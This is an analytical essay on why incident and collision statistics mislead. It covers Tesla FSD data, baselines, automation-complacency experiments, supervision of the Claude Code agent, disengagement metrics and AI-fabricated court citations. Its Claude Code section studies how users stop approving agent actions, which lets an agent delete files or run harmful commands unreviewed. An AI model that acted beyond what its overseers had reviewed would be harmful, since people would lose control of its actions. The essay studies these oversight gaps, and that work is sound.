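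Early European results show the same pattern. In Tesla's figures for five countries from April to July 2026, FSD had no collisions in 41.9 million highway kilometres, while manual driving had 88 in 429.3 million (EVWire, 2026). On other roads, FSD had 6 in 23.8 million kilometres and manual driving had 368 in 514.5 million (zecar). Across all roads, manual driving's collision rate per kilometre was about 5.3 times FSD's. Reweighting FSD's rates to the manual mix of highways and other roads lowers that ratio to about 3.5. Neither ratio is precise, because FSD had only six collisions, but the gap between them comes from the same difference in highway use. Highways made up 64% of FSD kilometres and 45% of manual ones.

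### How harder tasks can hide an improvement

When analysts compare FSD with its own past, the bias is in the opposite direction, and the crude collision rate understates the improvement. In the first ten months of 2024, FSD had 106 major collisions in 422 million miles, or 0.251 per million. In the same months of 2025 it had 0.200 per million, a fall of 20%. But drivers used FSD for a smaller share of highway miles in 2025 and a larger share on more dangerous roads, which pushed the crude rate up. Standardising the 2025 rates to the 2024 road mix gives 0.185 per million, a fall of 26%.

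These are again calculations from Tesla's figures, which include only 10 major collisions on arterials, 14 on local roads and 29 on highways for 2024. If collisions happen independently, a rough 95% interval for the 26% improvement runs from under 10% to about 40%. Urban collectors, where the rate fell by 43%, were the only class of road with a statistically significant change.

On highways, FSD's rate of major collisions rose by 17%. Chance could easily explain the rise, as Tesla notes, because the 2024 rate is based on so few collisions. But the rate would also rise if drivers began to use FSD in heavier traffic or worse weather on the same highways. Standardising by road class would not correct for that change, because all highway miles are in one class.

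The rate on each class of road still depends on what share of the software's errors the supervising drivers catch, so an improvement in the standardised rate can't be attributed to the software alone either.

### Differences within a road class

Tesla warns that weather, traffic, time of day and the complexity of the situation, such as unprotected turns or construction zones, may influence when drivers engage FSD. The company says it can't currently sort the fleet's miles by any of these factors, so it describes its results as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Tesla is less cautious in the dashboard's summary, where it concludes from falling collision rates that FSD is becoming safer.

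Drivers probably choose easier conditions for FSD. Tesla's own manual warns that rain, snow, fog, low light and direct sun can significantly degrade its performance. A driver who heeds this warning takes over in bad weather, so those dangerous miles count as manual driving. This makes FSD look better in comparison, especially when drivers follow the advice carefully. In his critique *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025), a specialist in automated vehicle safety, makes a similar point about reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare. People also find glare hard to drive in, so he expects FSD to get credit for "easier" miles.

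Drivers can also use Autopilot for some manoeuvres and not others on the same stretch of road. Goodall notes that drivers often switched it off to change lanes or to prepare to leave a freeway, both of which carry more risk than staying in a lane. This would lower the crash rate with Autopilot on and raise the rate with it off, even on the same type of road.

Tesla's figures on lane changes suggest that this kind of selection may be large. In October and November 2025, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while manual drivers had 528 in 106 million, about a hundred times FSD's rate. Over all highway driving in 2025, FSD's rate of minor collisions was about half the manual rate. The gap may be so much wider for lane changes because FSD is especially good at them, or because drivers make the urgent or awkward ones themselves and leave the routine ones to FSD.

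For this study, Tesla included only cars whose owners had enabled FSD. That removes some of the difference between people who choose the system and people who don't, but it doesn't account for when each owner uses it. The wider comparison of collision rates doesn't control for either. Koopman divides the 6.4 billion miles Tesla had reported by the roughly 2.9 million US vehicles equipped for FSD and gets about 2,200 miles per vehicle over its lifetime. Either many owners never use FSD or they use it for a small part of their driving, so the drivers and trips behind those miles could differ considerably from the average. Owners who pay for FSD may also be older or richer, or live near better roads.

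The standardised advantage of 48% is more likely to be too high than too low, because most of the reasons that Koopman, Goodall and Tesla's manual give suggest that people use FSD where driving is easier. Some remaining factors may bias the figure the other way. For example, some people may switch FSD on when they are tired or in stressful traffic, which would make it look worse.

### The choice of baseline

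Standardisation gives two groups the same task mix, but someone still has to choose the comparison group. In its November 2025 safety report, Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions with FSD than the US average. Koopman objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. Almost any new car would do well against that baseline, so the comparison can't show whether a Tesla is safer than another new car or whether FSD makes a Tesla safer.

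Koopman argues that the right baseline for the second question is a Tesla with active safety features on and FSD off. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for those manually driven Teslas and 1.5 million for the US average. Cars using FSD went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average car, but only 1.8 times as far as the manually driven Teslas. The dashboard's 2025 highway figures also give a ratio of 1.8 for the comparison with other Teslas. Koopman doesn't accept even this ratio as a measure of FSD's benefit, because the drivers and conditions differ. He also suspects that severe crashes are missing from the data, and that Tesla misses others by counting only crashes within five seconds of FSD use.

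Tesla also compares FSD with its early cars, which never had active safety features, and describes them as the closest match to the average vehicle on the road. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as those cars, its rate of major collisions would be 4.4 times lower than theirs, by a calculation from the dashboard. Against newer Teslas with active safety features, the factor adjusted for road type is 1.9, so the choice of baseline matters more here than the adjustment. Koopman also doubts that the early Teslas represent ordinary cars well. Off the highway, they averaged 776,000 miles between major collisions, while Tesla estimates the US average at 505,000.

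The "US average" for highways is partly based on Tesla's own cars. Tesla explains that the government data don't separate highways from other roads in a comparable way, so it took the relationship between highway and non-highway collision rates in its manually driven cars and applied it to the national rate. The resulting average would be wrong if other drivers' risks varied differently between roads. Koopman finds the split suspicious because federal fatality rates are higher on rural roads than on urban ones, while Tesla's baseline has nearly three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it. But rural roads aren't the same as highways, and fatal crashes follow a different pattern from crashes in general, so this objection is weaker than his one about the age of the cars.

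The types of crash differ too. The national count includes vehicles from crashes in which at least one car had to be towed, even if no airbag went off, while Tesla counts its own major collisions mainly by airbags. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports a claim that the cars were ten times safer. When Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared only airbag crashes, the estimate fell to about three times. That comparison still didn't account for vehicle age, which averaged 4.1 years for the Teslas and 12.8 for American cars in general.

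Tesla owners also tend to be older than other drivers. In a survey that Goodall used, almost half of the owners were aged 55 to 74, compared with 27% of licensed drivers, and few were under 25, the age group with the highest crash rate. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. He applied the same age distribution whether or not Autopilot was in use, so the adjustment affects comparisons with the public but not the 10% difference between driving with and without Autopilot.

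A company can also change a baseline it has already published. In January 2023, Tesla revised its past Autopilot reports and merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category. It said it had removed duplicates and events in which no restraint had deployed. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the old and new figures. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates for manual driving were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The new combined rate was 101.6, which would imply that almost nobody had used the features, even though emergency braking is on by default at the start of every drive. Autopilot's own rate fell only from 23.9 to 21.6, but its advantage over the published baseline grew from a factor of 2.0 to 4.7 for the same quarter. Goodall could not find a satisfactory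 explanation.

The Dutch vehicle authority (RDW), which approved FSD for use in the Netherlands in April 2026, chose a baseline closer to the one Koopman recommends. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW used data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD, as well as data it collected itself. Using recent Teslas removes most of the difference in vehicle age and equipment, but drivers' choices about when to switch FSD on still affect the comparison.

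## How trust changes the checking of a tool's work

Checking a tool's output takes time and attention, so people check less when they expect to find fewer mistakes. They then catch a smaller share of the mistakes, which can offset an improvement in the tool.

### Why people check less when failures are rare

Suppose a user believes that a tool fails with probability *f*. A check takes *m* minutes and finds an existing failure with probability *d*, and a missed failure costs the user *L* minutes. On average, checking saves time if:

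**f × d × L > m**

If a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of failures, and a missed failure wastes 100 minutes, checking saves time on average when the tool fails on more than 2.5% of tasks. A user whose tool fails on 4% of tasks should therefore check everything, which leaves 0.8 incidents per 100 tasks. If the failure rate drops to 2% and the user knows it, they should stop checking, and there will be 2 incidents per 100 tasks. The incident rate is then 2.5 times as high, although the tool fails half as often.

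The user still loses less time with the new tool. With the old one, checks and missed failures together took 280 minutes per 100 tasks. With the new one, missed failures take 200 minutes, whereas continuing to check everything would have taken 240 in total.

In practice, the catch rate would probably fall more gradually, because some outputs are quicker to check and some mistakes matter more. Users may also bear only part of the harm. If each missed failure wastes another 100 minutes of someone else's time, checking is worthwhile overall at any failure rate above 1.25%, so a user who thinks only of their own time stops checking too early.

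People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they check every item. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, partly because they gave up each search sooner.

### Experiments on missed failures

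*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early test of complacency in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the participant had to notice and press a key.

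*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), gives more detail on what appears to be the first of the study's two experiments. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the system's reliability was constant, and it corrected either 14 faults in every block or 9 in every block. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9.

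After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), gives average detection rates of 33% with constant reliability and 82% with varying reliability. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very well with either kind of system.

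The difference in catch rates outweighed the difference in reliability, so people and automation together missed fewer faults with the system that failed more often. The system that always corrected 14 faults per block left 2 for the participant, who would miss about 1.3 of them at a 33% catch rate. The varying system left an average of 4.5, but the participant would miss only about 0.8 of them at an 82% catch rate.

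However, in the experiment's constant-reliability groups, participants whose system missed 2 faults per block caught about the same share of those faults as participants whose system missed 7. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. With only 24 participants across four reliability schedules, this comparison is weak, but it suggests that people became less watchful because the system was predictable, regardless of how reliable it was.

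### Errors from following an aid

People who rely on an automated aid can miss events that it doesn't flag (*omission errors*) or follow its wrong instructions (*commission errors*). Researchers often call this tendency *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. In the study, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000).

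When the aid failed to announce an event, participants using the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those using only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

*Automation*, a NASA report on a comparison of this kind, concludes that omission errors came from having the aid, since people without it did better on the same events. But people with the aid did modestly better on events where it made no error. An incident record would include the harm from the aid's errors but not this benefit.

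The effect also depends on how much of the job the automation does. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, people and machines together generally did better in normal operation but worse when the automation failed. Problems were most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to recommending or choosing an action. The analysis covered the direction and statistical significance of these effects, so it doesn't show how many percentage points the catch rate falls.

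Professionals can make these errors in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

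| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The study compared ratings after correct suggestions with ratings after wrong ones. It had no group without suggestions, so the radiologists might have made some of these mistakes anyway. Radiologists also have more at stake when they read scans in clinical practice. Experience may not protect people in other fields either, since Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

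### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation plant experiments with John Lee, argued in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003) that missed failures do not prove complacency. He reasoned that someone with several things to watch should look less often at the more reliable ones, and will therefore miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. He would call someone complacent only if they looked less often than the best strategy requires, and sceptical if they looked more often.

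In the flight simulator, a fault disappeared after 10 seconds if neither the system nor the participant noticed it. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults the system missed, and someone who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about 83%. These figures happen to be close to the two groups' detection rates. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on what else the person could attend to, and the researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks.

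But one result suggests that the participants whose tool had constant reliability really were complacent. Those whose tool varied in reliability caught far more failures, yet did no worse on the other two tasks. If watching the gauges more closely didn't hurt their performance on those tasks, the participants with the constant tool were probably watching the gauges too little. The objection is stronger against studies that report only how many failures people missed.

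Wang and Pinto (2023) note in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that researchers still don't agree on a definition of complacency. They cite a working definition, close to Moray's, under which people are complacent only if they monitor the automation less often than is optimal and performance suffers as a result.

To tell complacency from sensible checking, researchers would need to record how often people look at the tool's output, for example with eye tracking or software logs. They could then compare that rate with the best one, given how often the tool fails, how much harm a missed failure does and how much time other tasks need. They could also make missed failures more serious and see whether people check more, as a sensible user would. The records would also distinguish people who never checked from those who looked at an error but failed to recognise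 it.

Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that nobody can pay perfect attention indefinitely, so people will miss some of a tool's failures however little they trust it.

The incident rate goes up whether people check less out of complacency or for good reasons, but the two cases call for different remedies. Reminders to pay attention might help a complacent user, but would waste the time of someone who already checks as much as makes sense for them. If that is still too little to protect the people who would be harmed, someone has to make checking easier or give the user more reason to do it.

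### How people supervise Claude Code

Some of the most detailed evidence on checking outside the laboratory comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a programmer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use the company's agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent run without approval.

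Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

The rise in automatic approval could mean that people supervise the agent less as they come to trust it. Once they stop approving each action, the agent can delete a file or run a harmful command before anyone has reviewed it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that growing trust,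 more ambitious tasks and product improvements may all have contributed.

Data from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, show a similar pattern. Humans were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share with no human involvement was therefore about two and a half times as high on complex tasks. If agents also fail more often on these tasks, people are checking less often where errors are more common. Both percentages are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

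Anthropic leans towards another interpretation, that experienced users supervise the agent differently. They let it work until something goes wrong and then step in, which would explain why they interrupt more often. Approving every action may not have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If new users approve most requests without reading them, turning the requests off removes few real checks.

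The higher interruption rate is weak evidence that people are watching as closely as before. Users who stop approving each action can no longer refuse a bad one, so they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions also happen for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupted to provide context or corrections in about 3% of turns. But the share of mistakes they caught depends on how many turns contained one, and experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which lead to more mistakes.

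The same problem affects Anthropic's data on its own staff. From August to December 2025, staff interventions fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff have less reason to step in if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Whether they caught a smaller share of its mistakes depends partly on the initial success rate. If it rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by only a quarter and interventions per failure fell, but if it rose from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two thirds and interventions per failure rose. This comparison is rough because the intervention figure covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

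Differences between users may also explain some of the rise in automatic approval with experience. Anthropic's charts by experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to approve everything automatically from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much each one changed. Some of the rise may also come from users changing a default setting they had always disliked.

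The results may not apply to other kinds of work either. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, while a lawyer may need almost as much expertise to check a brief as to write one. Anthropic expects the shift away from step-by-step approval to be slower or take a different form where checking is harder. To learn whether experienced users catch a larger or smaller share of mistakes, researchers would have to know where the mistakes are, as they did in a study that planted commands for 1,053 testers to catch.

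### Whether trust reduces checking of chatbots

A July 2026 survey casts doubt on whether trust affects checking at all. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, how far they agreed with statements including "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and one about double-checking information before acting on it. The correlation between these two answers was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). About two thirds said they double-checked, and some described it as a habit that had little to do with distrust.

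Pyae concludes that the data rule out a moderate or strong tendency for people who trust chatbots more to check them less. However, when Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to all ten rating questions, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still not statistically significant, but the exact figure means little when removing five people changes it this much.

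Measuring each attitude with one question also makes any real relationship look weaker. Suppose 60% of the variation in each answer reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. A true correlation of −0.47 would then appear as about −0.28, at the edge of the second interval. Pyae acknowledges that noise could hide a relationship, and describes the result as "no detectable association" rather than proof that trust and checking are independent.

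People may also report more checking than they do. Most respondents were students, many of them in computing or engineering, and may have learned that they are supposed to check a chatbot's answers.

The survey also compares different people at one point in time, while the catch rate in incident statistics changes when the same people start to behave differently. Careful people might check often, find that the chatbot is usually right and come to trust it. People with more trust would then check more than people with less, even if each person checked less as their own trust grew. Checking also depends on more than trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, so someone in a hurry may skip checks on a tool they don't much trust.

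In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, including their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some participants always checked, while others never did.

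This is better evidence on checking than a survey, because it doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty. It still doesn't prove that trust reduced checking. Yazan and colleagues measured general trust in chatbots after the task, so what participants found when they checked could have affected their ratings.

More checking doesn't always catch more errors. People who consulted other AI sources were more likely to answer correctly, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The researchers deliberately chose questions with conflicting or misleading information online, so web search may work better for ordinary questions. Still, a survey of how often people check doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

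Together, the two studies cast doubt on the simple rule that people who trust a tool more check it less. For some users, checking seems to be a habit that changes little from one answer to the next. If many users have such habits, an improvement in the tool would reduce their checking slowly or not at all. But neither study followed people long enough to test this.

### Where drivers look during lane changes

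Tesla also argues that people don't check less when they use its driver-assistance system, FSD. Its evidence for European regulators includes lane changes that FSD made in the company's engineering vehicles in Europe. Tesla reports that in over 90% of these, the driver made at least one relevant safety check before the car reached the lane line. It concludes that FSD "does not induce complacency" during manoeuvres that the system starts.

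The data don't support such a broad conclusion. Drivers of engineering vehicles are employed to test the system, so they have more reason to watch it than a customer driving home from work has. They are probably also better at recognising its mistakes. Even among these drivers, up to one lane change in ten may have happened without any of the checks Tesla counted.

A standard of one check is also easy to meet, because Tesla counts a look at a side mirror, a side window, the rear-view mirror or the car's screen. A driver who looked only at the screen would pass, although the screen shows what the car has detected and might leave out a vehicle it has missed. Gaze data can't show whether the driver understood what they saw or would have intervened in time.

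Tesla's data from customers in North America measure how often its driver-monitoring system warned drivers before a lane change. Across 513 million lane changes with FSD, the system issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, and prompted the driver to look at the road before 0.6%. Tesla takes this as a sign of high attentiveness. But 2.5% is almost 13 million lane changes, and a driver can avoid a warning without checking whether the next lane is clear.

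Tesla also has an interest in how regulators interpret these figures, because it submitted them with a request to let FSD start manoeuvres even when the car has just warned the driver to pay attention. A better test of complacency would record where ordinary owners look from their first weeks with FSD onwards, and compare this with how they check when changing lanes themselves. If owners checked less often as they gained experience, researchers would still need to know how often those drivers missed a hazard that FSD had also missed.

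## Which failures and how much use get recorded

When a driver sees a driver-assistance system making a mistake and takes over, the car can log a *disengagement*. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so even a small fleet soon produces enough to calculate a rate. But the log omits mistakes that drivers don't notice and includes times when a nervous driver took over although nothing was wrong. Both errors depend on how much drivers trust the system, so the disengagement rate can fall even if the software stays the same.

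### Disengagements as a safety measure

Suppose a system makes *q* serious mistakes per 1,000 miles and drivers catch a share *c* of them. Drivers also take over *u* times per 1,000 miles when they didn't need to. The number of disengagements per 1,000 miles is then:

**q × c + u**

The number of mistakes that nobody stops is *q* × (1 − *c*). In this invented example, three different changes each reduce disengagements from 14 to 9.5 per 1,000 miles.

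| Situation | Mistakes | Share caught | Unneeded takeovers | Disengagements | Mistakes nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 90% | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| System improves | 5 | 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Drivers trust it more | 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Drivers watch less | 10 | 45% | 5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

The number of unstopped mistakes halves in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises more than fivefold in the third, but an analyst who saw only the disengagement rate would report the same improvement of about a third each time. Anthropic's falling count of staff interventions in Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason.

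The best-known public disengagement figures come from California, where companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads had to report their disengagements and test miles each year. Lin and colleagues explain that the state never meant the reports to rank companies. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, and the reports left out simulations, private roads and some driving in other states. A company that told its test drivers to take over less readily would also have reported fewer disengagements per mile. California has since adopted rules that require more kinds of safety reporting, so newer figures may not be comparable with older ones.

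Tesla trains its European test drivers to use FSD "with as little human input as possible". This is a reasonable way to test what the software does by itself, but customers get no such instructions, so the test drivers' disengagement rate is weak evidence of how often customers would take over.

In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla cites falling disengagement rates among customers as a sign both that the system has improved and that drivers rely on it more. It argues that FSD must be getting safer because collision rates are falling even though drivers take over less often. This argument is better than one based on disengagements alone. If drivers had only become less watchful, collisions should have become more common, but they became less common off the highway.

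But both rates can fall while drivers watch less. If the system in the example made 5 mistakes per 1,000 miles instead of 10, and drivers caught 82% of them instead of 90%, uncaught mistakes would fall from 1 to 0.9 and necessary takeovers from 9 to 4.1. Both trends would look good, even though drivers would be missing 18% of the mistakes instead of 10%. Tesla's figures support the claim that driving with FSD has become safer off the highway, but they can't show that drivers are as attentive as before.

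### The five seconds before a crash

Counting crashes avoids some of these problems, but it requires a rule for which crashes to attribute to the system. Tesla counts a collision as an FSD collision if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before it. Without this rule, crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment or the system switched itself off just before impact would count as manual driving.

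Koopman argues that Tesla's five-second cutoff is too short. The US regulator's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds, and drivers can take much longer than five seconds to understand and respond to an unexpected danger. If a driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, when the car is already heading into danger, Tesla counts the crash as manual.

A few such cases could make a noticeable difference because FSD has so few crashes. In the first ten months of 2025, Tesla recorded 382 major collisions with FSD and 12,668 in manual driving with active safety features. If 38 of the manual crashes should have been counted under FSD, its collision rate would be 10% higher, while the manual rate would fall by only 0.3%. Outsiders can't check how many such cases there are because, as Koopman notes, Tesla redacts relevant data from the public version of its reports to the regulator.

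A longer window can wrongly attribute crashes to FSD. A car travelling at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so if a driver switches FSD off, leaves the motorway and hits another car at the junction, the crash could still be counted against FSD. Tesla could settle much of this dispute by publishing its crash rates for several windows, such as 5, 10 and 30 seconds.

The share of crashes the rule counts may also depend on how closely drivers watch. Attentive drivers tend to take over early, so if they crash anyway, the crash is more likely to fall outside the window. Drivers who have stopped watching take over late or not at all, and their crashes are counted as FSD crashes. If drivers became less attentive, FSD's recorded collision rate could rise faster than the real danger.

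### Crashes that the car doesn't report

Tesla relies on its cars to report collisions automatically. Koopman points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. He says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. In a lawsuit over another crash, Tesla said it didn't have a report that the car had sent. When Koopman wrote in November 2025, the regulator was investigating whether Tesla had under-reported crashes.

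Koopman thinks these gaps favour FSD. That is probably right when Tesla compares FSD with the US average, which doesn't depend on a Tesla's transmitter surviving. The gaps affect the comparison with manually driven Teslas less, because a violent crash can destroy the transmitter whoever is driving. If Tesla misses the same share of crashes in both groups, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio would still be wrong if FSD crashes were more often severe, for example because inattentive drivers didn't brake before impact. Either way, Tesla's count is a poor guide to deaths, which its dashboard doesn't report separately.

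Tesla also leaves out collisions that change the car's speed by less than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, unless an airbag or similar restraint goes off. By a rough calculation, a two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by about 2 km/h. Unless the impact set off a restraint, that collision would not count, however badly it injured the pedestrian.

A zero in the data may also mean that the events weren't recorded. In the dashboard, Tesla's early cars without active safety features have 189 major collisions but no minor ones over 161 million North American miles in 2025. Tesla explains in a note that these cars don't log minor collisions, and it leaves the cars out of that comparison.

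### Crashes without reliable mileage

The crash-reporting order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers both driver assistance and fully automated driving. It collects no mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it alone. Lin and colleagues add that some reports are incomplete or unverified, that several may describe the same crash, and that companies differ in how much they can find out. A company whose cars transmit crash data will probably learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, which will make its system look less safe.

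Even when a regulator has mileage data, gaps in the data can create an apparent safety benefit. In January 2017, NHTSA announced that the rate of airbag-deployment crashes per mile in Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the steering component of Autopilot. The comparison included all miles before and after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. It therefore avoided one problem with Tesla's own reports, which is that drivers choose to use the system on easier miles.

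NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research company, sued to get them, received the data in November 2018 and published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The regulator had counted 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles.

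The problem was in the mileage, because for many cars Tesla had supplied only the last known odometer reading before Autosteer was installed and the next one after, not the reading at installation. If those readings were 1,000 and 9,000 miles, NHTSA left the 8,000 miles between them out of both the "before" and "after" totals. Quality Control Systems Corp. found such a gap in 8,881 of the 43,781 cars. For another 14,791 cars with no reading on either side of installation, NHTSA assumed that Autosteer had been there from the start, even though three of their airbag deployments were in the "before" group.

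Most of the uncounted miles came from cars with few recorded miles before installation. Leaving them out made the calculated crash rate before installation too high. Another 41 million miles before installation would have eliminated the improvement, according to a calculation from NHTSA's totals.

Only 5,714 cars, 13% of the total, had complete mileage records. In these cars, airbag deployments rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This undermines NHTSA's claim, but it is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes, because these cars may not have been typical and drivers may have changed their habits as the cars got older. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found, to its surprise, that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag deployment, which suggests problems in the data or the model. It reports the increase with the caveat "if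 these data are to be believed".

Insurance records don't depend on these odometer readings. In those records, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant difference in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

### AI-fabricated citations in court

The number of incidents involving AI-fabricated citations is public, but the amount of AI use is unknown. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives yearly US totals from Charlotin's database: 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by 27 July. By 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal data vendor Vaquill.

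A case is recorded only if someone drafts a filing with AI, the AI invents something and the person doesn't catch it. Then an opponent or a judge has to notice, the judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. These steps multiply, so modest changes in several of them can produce a very large change in the yearly total. Recorded American cases increased 14-fold from 2024 to 2025. If AI drafting, the share of fabrications that people failed to catch, and the share that courts noticed and wrote about had each risen 2.4-fold, that would explain the whole increase.

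None of these factors is well measured. In the survey of summer associates, the share using AI rose from 80% to 96%, an increase of only a fifth. But summer associates are trainees at law firms, and people representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases. Nobody knows how many people who represent themselves draft with AI. It is also unclear whether lawyers now check less, or whether more of them use AI and check its output as poorly as before.

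Worse tools could account for part of the increase. In tests by Liu and her colleagues, the share of citations that ChatGPT fabricated rose about fivefold between mid-2024 and GPT-5.1. However, GPT-5.1, the last version they tested, came out in late 2025, so it can't have affected many of that year's cases. Court records can't show whether worse tools caused the increase because they seldom identify the tool. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyzes 114 American cases involving lawyers. The tool was named in only 34 of them, and about half of those involved ChatGPT. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT is less reliable or just more popular without knowing how many lawyers use each tool.

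Pfefferkorn also found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were lawyers working alone. Small firms may have less time and fewer colleagues to check their work, or they may use AI more. They also write a large share of all filings, and without knowing that share, nobody can tell whether their failure rate is unusually high.

Judges have more reason to look for fabrications than they did in 2023. Judges increasingly complain that fake citations distract from the merits of cases, according to Bloomberg Government. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify the authorities they cite, and Charlotin has developed an automated checker that detects fabricated references. Better detection would raise the count even if people were filing fewer invented cases.

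Langham sees rapid acceleration in the yearly totals, but the count has grown fairly steadily during 2026, by about 3.2 American cases a day from January to late July and 3.4 a day from then until 10 October. Perhaps people have started to check more carefully, or judges no longer write about every fake citation. The person who compiles the count, largely alone, may also have reached the limit of what he can add.

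Other lists of the same problem give different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's count with the number of decisions that the two main American legal databases had marked with a warning about unverified citations.

| Source, early June 2026 | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
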